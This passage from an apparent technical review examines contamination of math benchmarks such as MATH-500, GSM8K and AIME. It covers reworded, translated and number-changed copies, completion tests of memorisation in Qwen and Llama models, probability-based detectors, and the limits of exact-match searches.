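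More recent checks of math training sets mostly count near-copies. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) compares its own dataset and five others with MATH-500. It reports that most of the other five contain some problems with over 90% string similarity to MATH-500 problems, and that its own contains none. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that open training sets contained tens of MATH-500 questions that were identical or differed only in their numbers. It reports finding no such questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Neither paper separates the identical questions from the altered ones.

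Developers now have models write large numbers of new problems based on old ones, and a model given a MATH problem as a starting point can easily produce the same problem in other words. The frequency of rewording matters most for these model-written problems, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many of those derived from MATH, GSM8K or AIME are reworded test items. The share is probably higher than in forum posts, because these systems are designed to reword problems, while students who want help have every reason to paste the original text.

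### Does a reworded copy raise the score?

Reworded copies matter mainly if models benefit from training on them. To test whether they do, Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 models on reworded GSM8K test questions that n-gram matching could not detect, then gave them the original test.

| Extra training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| Original test questions | 100% | 100% |
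| Reworded test questions | 86.7% | 95.3% |

One GSM8K problem is about a woman who sells the eggs that she doesn't eat or bake with. Its reworded version shares no run of more than four words with the original, but it keeps all the quantities: 16 eggs, three for breakfast, four for muffins and $2 per egg. A model that learned which calculation goes with those quantities could solve the reworded problem without the original sentences.

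The size of the effect is weak evidence about accidental leaks, because the team trained directly on the whole reworded test, whereas a real leak is a few pages among billions. They also showed the untrained models five worked examples before each question and the trained models none, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the result does show that a copy that n-gram matching misses can still raise scores almost as much as the original.

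A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set. With about 100 copies, the models scored near the maximum on the original problems. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as without contamination, because the models had memorised only the text.

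One experiment reworded the training data and the other reworded the test, but the difference between the models probably matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues used models with 34 to 344 million parameters that could solve practically no MATH problems on their own. The Llama 2 models were at least 20 times larger and could already solve some GSM8K problems, so they could presumably recognise a familiar problem in new words. Current models are much better at this, so the Llama result is the better guide to how they would respond to a reworded leak.

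### Same problem, different numbers

Yang and colleagues also found a pair of GSM8K problems, one from the test data and one from the training data. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The problem asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's.

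Let a be the person's age now and T the age at which the relations hold. At that point, the other two are 2T and T/2 years old. Subtracting T − a years from each gives

$$2T + \frac{T}{2} - 2(T - a) = \frac{T}{2} + 2a.$$

For Emil this is 12 + 38 = 50, and for Diane it is 15 + 32 = 47. A model that memorised "47" would get the test problem wrong, but one that learned the steps would get it right.

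The paper presents the pair as a case where only the numbers differ, but the names and the order of the sentences differ too. This matters for detection. *Light-R1* describes an exact-match search that ignores digits, which would catch a problem copied with new numbers but not this pair. String similarity has the opposite weakness from the one a reader might expect. *DeepMath-103K* uses a measure based on insertions and deletions, which for two texts a and b is

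$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{|a| + |b|},$$

where d is the smallest number of characters that someone must insert or delete to turn one text into the other, and |a| and |b| are the lengths. Here are its values for pairs of problems from this section, without any cleaning beforehand:

| Pair | Same answer? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest-sum problem, with 1/2 changed to 1/4 | no | 99.3% |
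| The smallest-sum problem in its two notations | yes | 89.5% |
| The two problems about multiples of 11 | yes | 64% |

A threshold of 90% flags the only pair with different answers and misses the two real copies. The measure can still be useful, since a problem with one changed number may also be worth removing. But its counts mix real copies with altered problems and leave out thoroughly reworded copies.

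Yang and colleagues leave it to the research community to debate whether problems with changed numbers count as contamination. They worry that models trained on such problems mainly memorise solutions and do poorly on unfamiliar patterns, so that the score no longer measures mathematical skill. Schaeffer and colleagues found no evidence of a broader effect in their small models, which failed on both reworded problems and problems with changed numbers. But those models were too weak to learn the method, so the result doesn't tell us what a strong model would do.

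There is also a good argument against calling number-changed problems contamination. Training problems are supposed to teach methods that work on the test, which is why GSM8K has a training set. A rule against every problem with the same structure as a test item would exclude many ordinary practice problems. It is reasonable to count number-changed problems separately. They don't contain the test item, because the answer is different, but a high score on a test full of familiar templates is weaker evidence of general skill than the same score on unfamiliar ones.

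Using new competitions doesn't avoid the difficulty entirely. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent contests, warns that versions of a new problem may already have appeared in earlier contests or on forums. A model that has seen an older version has an advantage, even though nobody copied the benchmark and the wording may be quite different.

### Translated problems

Translation changes nearly all the words at once. A French page might state the smallest-sum problem like this:

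`Les nombres réels $x$ et $y$ vérifient $x \geq \frac{1}{2}$ et $y \geq \frac{1}{3}$. Quelle est la plus petite valeur possible de la somme $x + y$ ?`

Even with standardised notation, it shares at most five consecutive tokens with the English version (`x ge 1 / 2`), so an 8-gram search finds no match.

Problems with long formulas are an exception, because the formula is the same in every language. One MATH test problem is to simplify $(x^5+3x^2+3x^5)-(x^7+2x^2+6x^5)$, which has 31 tokens when split into single symbols. A 13-token search with standardised notation would find the problem on a French or Chinese page. This gives mathematics an advantage over history or literature, where translation leaves only names and dates unchanged, but the advantage doesn't extend to word problems such as those in GSM8K.

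Models can carry what they learn from a translation back into English. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated the test items of three benchmarks into seven languages, trained two models on one translation at a time, and tested them in English. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Benchmark | Before | After training on a translation (lowest to highest) | After training on the English test |
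|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA (math) | 42.0% | 81.7% to 95.1% | 97.8% |
| MMLU (exams) | 63.8% | 65.3% to 80.6% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.8% | 46.2% to 79.9% | 91.6% |

The math benchmark gained the most by far in every language. The second model, Qwen1.5 7B, showed the same pattern, and its MathQA score rose from 39.0% to between 77.0% and 90.4%. The authors suggest that models memorise operations on numbers more easily than reasoning in words. Another likely reason is that numbers and formulas survive translation intact, while Llama 3 8B, the model used to translate, may have garbled some of the science questions. MathQA's lower starting score also left more room for improvement. As in the GSM8K experiment, the team deliberately overtrained the models, so the gains show what is possible rather than typical.

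*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems in real training data. It also describes a process that could create many more translated problems by accident. NVIDIA's team had models translate English documents, including mathematics and question-answering text, into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.83 trillion tokens. For the twelve main languages, the instructions told the model to preserve mathematical expressions. If a source document quotes a benchmark problem, the output may contain it in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, and a search for the English wording would miss these versions. Developers can avoid this by searching the English documents before translating them.

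### Reworded copies of code and logic problems

The largest search for reworded copies so far did not cover math problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded copies of tasks from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, and two reasoning benchmarks, MuSR and ZebraLogic. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They then used a language model to judge the closest candidates for the programming tasks.

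They found at least one match for all MBPP tasks and for 76% of CodeForces problems. They then applied several published filters to the matching pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

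No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and the filters combined missed nearly 90% of the CodeForces pairs. That miss rate can't be assumed to hold for reworded math problems, because people independently write the same short programming task more often than the same competition problem about a triangle. Programmers often need to flatten a nested list, for example, so many independent versions of that task exist.

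The study also uses a much broader definition of a copy. It counts a training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, which includes more general tasks and tasks that supply the key idea. Many of these wouldn't be reworded copies in the sense used here. The Olmo team had also already filtered the data, so the study couldn't find any copies of benchmark items that their filter had removed. This would make filters of the same kind look worse than they are.

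The closest candidate was a match for only 28% of CodeForces problems, but 76% had a match among the closest 100 in each dataset. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest candidate in at least some of their searches. If they did the same for MATH, their count of 79 may be much too low.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on copies of some items helps with the others. They trained Olmo 3 on altered versions of half of MuSR, a set of story-based puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half the model had not seen in any form. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied tasks and 2.4 on the rest, while altered copies raised it by 8.7 points on the copied tasks and 7.2 on the rest. On ZebraLogic, altered copies made little difference or lowered the score.

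Three models were trained on data in which copies of each item made up about 4 in 10,000 examples, the estimated rate for real data. They scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than models trained without copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the score of the model trained without copies fell.

These gains complicate comparisons of a model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged items, such as the one for Llemma. If altered copies raise accuracy equally on both groups, the comparison shows no effect even though the overall score is too high. Whether this happens on MATH is unknown, but Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers could run the same search and training experiment with competition problems.

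## Does fixed wording help when only the model can be examined?

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still check whether the model has memorised a question. In partial-prompt completion, they give the model the first part of the question and compare its continuation with the real ending.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off a MATH-500 problem after "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n^{th}$ power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question about divisors, with five answer options. Nothing in the opening words suggests $2^{24}$, so Qwen's continuation is hard to explain as a guess.

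### Why the test needs fixed wording

If everyone copies a question in the same words, a model that has memorised it has one right way to continue, whereas an essay or a chat reply has many acceptable continuations. A model trained on ten essays about the French Revolution and a model also trained on an eleventh might both finish the eleventh sensibly without matching its real ending, and a tester then couldn't tell which model had been trained on it.

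The same problem arises when a math question circulates in two wordings. The model tends to produce the more common wording, so if the benchmark uses the other, an exact comparison fails to detect that the question was memorised.

A rough calculation shows how well the test can work when the wording is fixed. Suppose the model's first choice for the next token is right with probability q at every step, independently. It then reproduces an ending of m tokens with probability $q^m$. For a 40-token question, with invented values of q, the results are:

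| Share of the question shown | Tokens left | Memorised (q = 0.98) | Guessing (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 85% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 16 | 72% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 24 | 62% | <0.001% |

Testing with a longer ending makes lucky guesses much rarer but misses a few more memorised questions. In practice, some endings are easier to guess than others because they consist almost entirely of stock phrases.

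### The Qwen results

Reinforcement learning normally trains a model by rewarding good answers, but researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues, who were not part of that research, tried to explain why. One possible explanation was that Qwen had already memorised the test.

They therefore ran the completion test on six math benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 80%, 60% or 40% of the problem.

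| Benchmark (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 80% | 60% | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B: 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC (83) | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva-Math (272) | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

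AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench were released after both models. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 273 of the 500 problems in the older MATH-500 benchmark, but none of the problems in the two newer ones.

Memorisation is by far the most likely explanation for the MATH-500 and AMC results. The comparison with newer problems does not show this by itself, because MATH-500 problems might just have more predictable endings. If they did, Llama should have completed many of them too, and it did not. Qwen also did no better than Llama on LiveMathBench, so it is not simply better at guessing how math questions end. Corpus searches have found MATH-500 problems in other training data, which also makes memorisation plausible.

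The evidence for AIME 2024 is weaker, because 20% of 30 problems is only six. If the model were equally likely to complete problems from both years, a gap of six to none would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

### Some endings can be guessed

Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, although it can't have seen them. Qwen completed five. A likely reason is that AIME answers must be whole numbers from 0 to 999, so problems with a fractional answer often end by asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator in the same stock words. This wording is fixed but not distinctive, so it causes false alarms here, as it does in a corpus search.

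Qwen's 56.7% on AIME 2024 should therefore be compared with its 16.7% on AIME 2025, not with zero. A tester without newer problems or a second model might count every completed ending as a leak.

Looser scoring makes the baseline more important. Wu and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.1 out of 100 on MATH-500, but it also scored 32.8 on LiveMathBench, where it completed no question exactly. Unrelated endings share enough common words to produce a substantial score. Fixed wording lets the tester require an exact match, and the exact-match baseline at 60% was zero on both sets of new problems.

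### Answering questions that the model has not fully seen

The second test was whether the model gave the correct answer after seeing only part of the question. These are the results for MATH-500, in percent:

| Model | Whole question | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 53.8 | 31.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
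| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |

Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen's 53.6% with the basic Llama model's 2.4%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because this Llama model solved only 1.6% of the problems when given the whole question, so its score could hardly fall when given only part of it.

Llama's Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, is a better baseline. It answered 15% of the problems correctly from 60% of the text. Some of these problems may be solvable from that portion alone. Llama may also have seen some of the problems, so it is an imperfect control. Even so, with 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its full-question score, while Llama Instruct kept about a third. On LiveMathBench, the same Qwen model's score fell from 7% to 2%.

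A model can also memorise a question without its answer. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems but answered only four correctly, and it did no better when given the whole question. Some of the 17 probably had stock endings. The rest are consistent with the Llemma team's finding that many copies of a question on web pages came without the correct answer. Qwen also answered four correctly from just 40% of the text, so it had probably memorised a few answers as well.

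### Do the random rewards add to the evidence?

Wu and colleagues then tested whether memorisation explained the gains from random rewards. They generated new arithmetic expressions, called RandomCalculation, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

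They suggest that the gains on MATH-500 come from a limit in the training method, which stops responding once an update has changed a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the limit never stops its probability from rising. A token with probability 0.5 hits the limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already predicts confidently, including memorised answers.

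This experiment is weaker evidence of contamination than the completion test. Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and random rewards might bring out a general skill that helps with one and not the other. Wu and colleagues also attribute much of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to Qwen's standard chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 from the plain question but only 50.6% when they wrapped the question in that format.

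### A low completion rate does not clear a model

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3, the next generation. The table shows exact completions of MATH-500 questions when the model is given the first 60% of each question. A base model has had only its initial training on a large corpus, while a post-trained model has also been trained as an assistant.

| Size | Base model | Post-trained model |
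|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Post-training can't remove a problem from the data that the base model has already seen. Someone who tested only the post-trained 8B model would find a rate close to Llama's 3.8% and might wrongly conclude that the model was uncontaminated. On AMC, the rate fell from 41.0% to zero after post-training. Model size also affects the test's results. If the three base models saw the same leaked problems, the test found at most half as many in the smallest model as in the largest.

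*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the completion test on several models and reports that Qwen3-8B shows the same contamination pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The appendix calls the effect weaker, and in one of the paper's tests of the model's internal workings, Qwen3-8B behaved more like the models the paper considered clean. The name Qwen3-8B usually means the post-trained version, which would fit the weaker result.

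They also conclude from low completion rates that OLMo 2 7B had no prior contamination. But OLMo 2's training corpus is public, and Anand's search found 77 MATH-500 problems in it. The model probably saw these problems without memorising them well enough to repeat them. If so, the completion test missed a leak that a simple text search could find.

### Is Minerva-Math contaminated?

Yan and colleagues treat Minerva-Math as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completions on it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed one of the 272 problems exactly when given 60% of each question, and eight when given 80%. Llama completed six when given 80%.

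The two teams used different criteria. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva-Math because accuracy on it, like accuracy on MATH-500, changed most after training with random or incorrect rewards. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. This assumes that the improvement came from memorised answers, which is the point in doubt. The model also went from wrong to right on some LiveMathBench questions, but the team attributes this to better formatting and similar effects, because the same questions improved under every kind of reward.

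They also reset part of three middle layers to its state before the reward training. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions then fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva-Math, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. So the gains on MATH-500 and Minerva-Math depend on the same layers, but that doesn't show that Minerva-Math questions were in the training data.

A model trained on reworded copies could learn the answers without being able to complete the benchmark's questions. Better formatting could also explain the gains, so contamination of Minerva-Math is unproven.

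### What did Qwen's developers filter?

The 13-gram filter in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* should have caught many of the MATH-500 problems. The filter can miss short problems, but these can't account for all 273 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions. Anand counted 154 problems, out of 500, that are too short to contain a run of 15 words. Even if the model had completed all 154, about 119 of its completions would be of longer problems.

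The model reproduced the benchmark's notation exactly, so it had probably seen copies in that form. Differences in notation can also hide a copy from a 13-gram search, but they don't explain this case well. The filter may have failed in some other way, or some of the training data may never have gone through it. The completion test can't distinguish these possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues list the earlier Qwen2 among the few models whose developers had published an analysis of overlap between training data and test sets. The researchers checked whether each developer had described a method and reported results, but not whether the method worked.

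### Tests based on probabilities

Partial-prompt completion records only whether the model writes the right text. A tester who can see the probability that the model gives to each token has more information. The usual summary is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ are the tokens of the text. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the predictions get worse.

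Low perplexity on a benchmark is not enough to show a leak, since formulaic text is easy to predict anyway. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used ChatGPT to reword each item and compared the model's perplexity on the two versions. A model that has memorised the text should predict the original wording better than the rewording, and that difference is the evidence of a leak.

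"Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models" tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH. It measured perplexity and how often a model correctly predicted the next five tokens from a random point in an item. In the paper's worked example, a model succeeds 38.47% of the time on the original training items and 21.52% on reworded ones, a relative fall of 44%. The paper then compared the fall on a benchmark's training items with the fall on its test items. If the two are equal, either both sets leaked or neither did.

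The continuations also made it possible to examine single items. Qwen-1.8B, an early and very small Qwen model, got all five sampled continuations right for 223 GSM8K training items, 67 MATH training items, and 25 MATH test items from a sample of 3,000. Only the test items suggest contamination, because the others are meant for training.

This method depends on formatting as well as wording. Aquila2-34B, another Chinese model, had accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, but it always predicted "The answer is" where the benchmark marks the final answer with "####". The leaked copies had apparently been reformatted, and the continuation test had trouble detecting even a complete leak. Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can identify only items in their original format and wording.

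### A test on naturally leaked problems

Studies of these detectors often create a leak by training a model on test items just before the experiment. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025) instead uses existing leaks. Its dataset, MathCONTA, has 50 problems with solutions copied word for word from OpenWebMath and 50 problems that do not occur in it. Both halves contain the same mix of word problems, competition problems and forum questions.

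Mathis tested six kinds of detector on four models trained on OpenWebMath, including Llemma. One was Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, such as the lowest 20%. The idea is that a text the model was trained on should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. Another was the continuation test from the 2024 study.

After tuning the detectors on 70 problems, Mathis tried them on the other 30. Guessing would be right half the time. Across the four models, Min-K% was right 56% of the time and the continuation test 53%. The other four detectors scored between 48% and 50%. No detector was significantly better than guessing, and combining them by majority vote didn't help.

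The study is small. Its 120 test cases are the same 30 problems tried on four models, and the 95% confidence interval for Min-K% runs from 48% to 64%. A study this size could have missed a detector that was right 60% of the time, but it would have detected one accurate enough to judge individual problems.

The leaked problems had completely fixed wording, so fixed wording alone isn't enough for these tests to work. Repetition probably explains the difference from the Qwen results. People have copied MATH-500 and AMC problems to many places, while a forum question may appear on a single page. Zhang and colleagues warn that tests without access to the training data may work only if a text occurred in it often enough.

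The leaks didn't help the four models much either. They solved 28% of the leaked problems and 20% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Poorly matched texts can make a detector look better than it is. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains that if all the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, a program can separate them by topic and style without using the model. When the two groups are properly matched, probability-based tests do little better than chance. Mathis tried to match them by using the same kinds of sources and copying their typesetting quirks, but had to write the clean word problems specially. Any remaining difference in style should have made detection easier, so the poor results are more convincing.

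Even a careful baseline adds uncertainty. Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activity and got one apparently significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline raised the p-value to 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that contamination detectors can also fail on reasoning models after further training.

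### Does this give math an advantage over prose?

Official wording can also help reveal memorisation of prose. In a 2023 precursor to partial-prompt completion, testers gave a model a dataset's name and the first part of an item, then checked whether it produced an exact or similar copy of the rest. Mathis reports that this method flagged GPT-4 as contaminated with AG News, a collection of news articles, and XSum, a set of news summaries. In another test, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to fill in a wrong answer option that had been hidden from an MMLU question. ChatGPT reproduced the option exactly 52% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 57% of the time.

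*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) uses a multiple-choice test to check whether a model can pick out a benchmark item's exact wording. The choices are the original item, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". Since the meaning is nearly the same in each version, only the exact wording can guide the choice. The paper sets up the quiz for GSM8K as well as for news, film reviews and dialogue summaries.

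Models often favour certain answer positions, so the quiz needs a baseline too. The researchers first replace the original with a fourth reworded version and record how often the model picks each position. They then put the original in a position that the model tends to avoid, and correct for chance with

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of originals that the model picks and $p_e$ is how often it picked that position when the original was absent. If a model picks 60% of the originals and had picked that position 12% of the time before, κ is about 0.55. The estimated contamination is then between 55% and 60%.

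All these tests can work on any text that people copy unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested only math benchmarks, so their high completion rates don't show that math is easier to check than news. A fair comparison would train a model on equally many copies of math questions and news paragraphs of similar length, then compare its completion rates on each kind with its rates on unseen texts of the same kind. The result is hard to predict. An arbitrary number such as $2^{24}$ is almost impossible to guess, so an exact completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but math questions also have stock endings that a model can guess without having seen them.

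## How should the result of a contamination check on a math benchmark be read?

Many developers depend on exact-match search to detect contamination in math benchmarks. Their reports usually give the number of matches but not the share of leaked problems that the search would miss, so a reader can't tell from the match count alone whether the search is reliable. Two checks from 2026 show how much a reader can conclude from these reports.

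### Few matches in a very large corpus

The developers of *K2-Horizon*, a family of six open language models, searched their training data for items from 208 benchmarks. They split each item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, and used the Olmo 3 tool with an index of 8-token runs. They deleted documents that scored at least 0.85, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Anyone who tests these models on a math benchmark outside those 18 can't assume that its problems are absent from the training data.

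Matches were rare, affecting at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. But a low share of documents doesn't mean that few problems leaked. In the *MixtureVitae* corpus, fewer than one document in a million overlapped enough with GSM8K to count as contaminated. Yet 84 of the 1,319 test problems (6.4%) shared at least one 13-word run with the corpus. (The rule for documents was stricter and required three matching runs.)

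Each of the 1,619 matches that *K2-Horizon* lists for MATH-500 is a pair of one document and one problem. The matches could come from 400 problems that appear in about four documents each, or from 20 that appear in about 80 each. To know how much of the benchmark leaked, a reader needs the number of distinct problems, which the table doesn't give.

The *K2-Horizon* search found no matches for AIME 2025. But its score combines the question and the answer, so a page with only an AIME question may have scored below the 0.85 cutoff. The developers also state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This limitation is serious because their corpus includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it rephrased or translated from web pages. If one of those pages quoted a contest problem verbatim, the synthetic version may have reworded it.

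### What planted copies show

The other check, in *ResearchMath-14K*, compared the dataset's 14,056 research-level problems with 1,097 problems from five benchmarks. It found no shared run of 14 or 18 words among the benchmark problems long enough to test. *ResearchMath-14K* also tested the search by adding 71 of the dataset's own problems to the list of benchmark problems, and the search found all 71.

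Testing the search on planted copies is worthwhile, because a broken program would also report no matches. But a planted verbatim copy is normalised the same way as the original and produces the same hashes, so an exact-match search will find it unless the program has a bug. The test therefore measures recall only for verbatim copies, and only for the easiest of those, because the planted problems had no changed notation, missing fraction bars or added words, all of which occur on real web pages.

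Finding no contamination is weak evidence that no reworded copies leaked, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a search finds each verbatim copy with probability 95% and each reworded copy with probability 5%, independently. If k problems have leaked, each as a single reworded copy, the search misses all of them with probability $0.95^k$. For 58 problems this is about 5%, the same as the chance of missing a single verbatim copy. If all 30 problems of AIME 2025 had leaked this way, the search would have a 21% chance of finding none of them.

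A check that finds no overlap is more convincing when there are other reasons to expect none. Open research problems are unlikely to duplicate high-school contest problems in any wording, so the lack of overlap between *ResearchMath-14K* and AIME is easy to believe. Overlap with the research-level benchmarks is more plausible and would be harder to find. A model rewrote every problem in the dataset to make it self-contained, increasing the average length from 290 to 1,192 characters. The team searched both the earlier and the rewritten versions, but this can find a shared problem only if the benchmark's wording is close to one of them.

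The check also covers only the new dataset. The models the team trained on it had already been trained on other data, which may have included the same benchmarks.

### An example with 500 problems

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 problems are contaminated, each by either a verbatim copy or a reworded one. The search finds 95% of the verbatim copies and 5% of the reworded copies, and it wrongly flags 1% of the clean problems. The table compares two mixes of verbatim and reworded copies. All the numbers are invented.

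| | 60 verbatim, 40 reworded | 20 verbatim, 80 reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies found | 57 | 19 |
| Reworded copies found | 2 | 4 |
| Clean problems wrongly flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Problems flagged | 63 | 27 |
| Precision | 94% | 85% |
| Recall | 59% | 23% |
| Contaminated problems among the unflagged | 41 of 437 (9.4%) | 77 of 473 (16.3%) |

The same number of problems leaked in both cases, but the benchmark with more reworded copies looks cleaner because its hit rate is 5.4%, compared with 12.6% for the other. Precision is high in both columns, so a developer who reads the flagged problems would find mostly real leaks and might wrongly conclude that the search works well.

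If v is the share of leaked problems that leaked verbatim, the overall recall is

$$0.95\,v + 0.05\,(1 - v) = 0.05 + 0.9\,v.$$

Recall falls by nine points for every ten-point fall in v, the share of contaminated questions that are verbatim copies. A difference between subjects would probably matter less. Suppose history questions are harder to match than math questions, so that the search finds only 85% of their verbatim copies. With 60 verbatim and 40 reworded copies, the search would miss 47 contaminated history questions, compared with 41 in math. Changing the mix of verbatim and reworded copies in the math benchmark raised the number missed to 77.

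The mix of exact and reworded copies depends largely on where the training text comes from. Forum posts and copied datasets tend to keep a problem's wording, while model-written problems often change it. The same search for benchmark problems can therefore work well on forum pages and badly on synthetic problems.

### When removing the flagged problems doesn't change the score

Developers sometimes remove the flagged problems and test the model again. When *MixtureVitae* did this with the 84 flagged GSM8K problems, its model's accuracy went from 53% to 54%. The paper concludes that this "rules out the possibility" that leaks explain the model's strong results in math and coding.

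The result is good evidence that the problems with a match didn't raise the score. It is much weaker evidence about problems that have only reworded copies in the training data, because those problems are in the benchmark both before and after the removal. Reworded copies are a real possibility because the training data includes MetaMathQA, a set of math questions that a language model rewrote.

The 500-problem example shows how misleading an almost unchanged score can be. Suppose a model solves 50% of the clean problems and 90% of the contaminated ones. Its score on the whole benchmark is 58%, which is 8 points too high. These are its scores after the developer removes the flagged problems:

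| Mix of copies | Score after removal | Apparent effect of leaks | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 verbatim, 40 reworded | 53.8% | 4.2 points | 8 points |
| 20 verbatim, 80 reworded | 56.5% | 1.5 points | 8 points |

If most of the copies were reworded, the developer would see a fall of 1.5 points and might decide that leaks hardly mattered. Comparing accuracy on problems with and without a hit has the same weakness, because the group without a hit still contains leaked problems.

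Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, argue similarly that when a detector examines a model instead of its training data, any leaked items it misses stay in the filtered benchmark. They add that filtering changes the benchmark, so the new score cannot be compared directly with earlier results on the full set. Their alternative keeps every item and slightly alters the model's internal representation of each question to disrupt memorised answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and a less contaminated version of the model for comparison.

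### What can supplement a search?

The easiest improvement is to match questions separately from solutions. A page with a benchmark question and a new solution then counts as a full match with the question. This also causes more false alarms from short questions and stock phrases, and discards some useful training text. *K2-Horizon* deletes the whole document when it finds a match, so matching questions separately would remove a long forum thread that quotes just one benchmark problem.

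Normalising formulas lets a contamination check find copies that differ only in notation. It takes programming work, and the developer has to normalise the entire corpus in the same way as the benchmark. If the rules are too loose, they also treat different problems as the same, so someone has to inspect a sample of the new matches.

Developers can find reworded copies by combining an embedding search with a language model's judgment. Spiesberger and colleagues converted 260 GB of text into embeddings, which took about two days on eight H100s, powerful processors for AI work. The text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, so the search could show that reworded copies exist but couldn't find those in the other 99%. The released training data of *K2-Horizon* is 21.6 TB, about 83 times as much text, and embedding it on the same eight processors would take more than five months. Many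 teams smaller than the large developers couldn't afford this.

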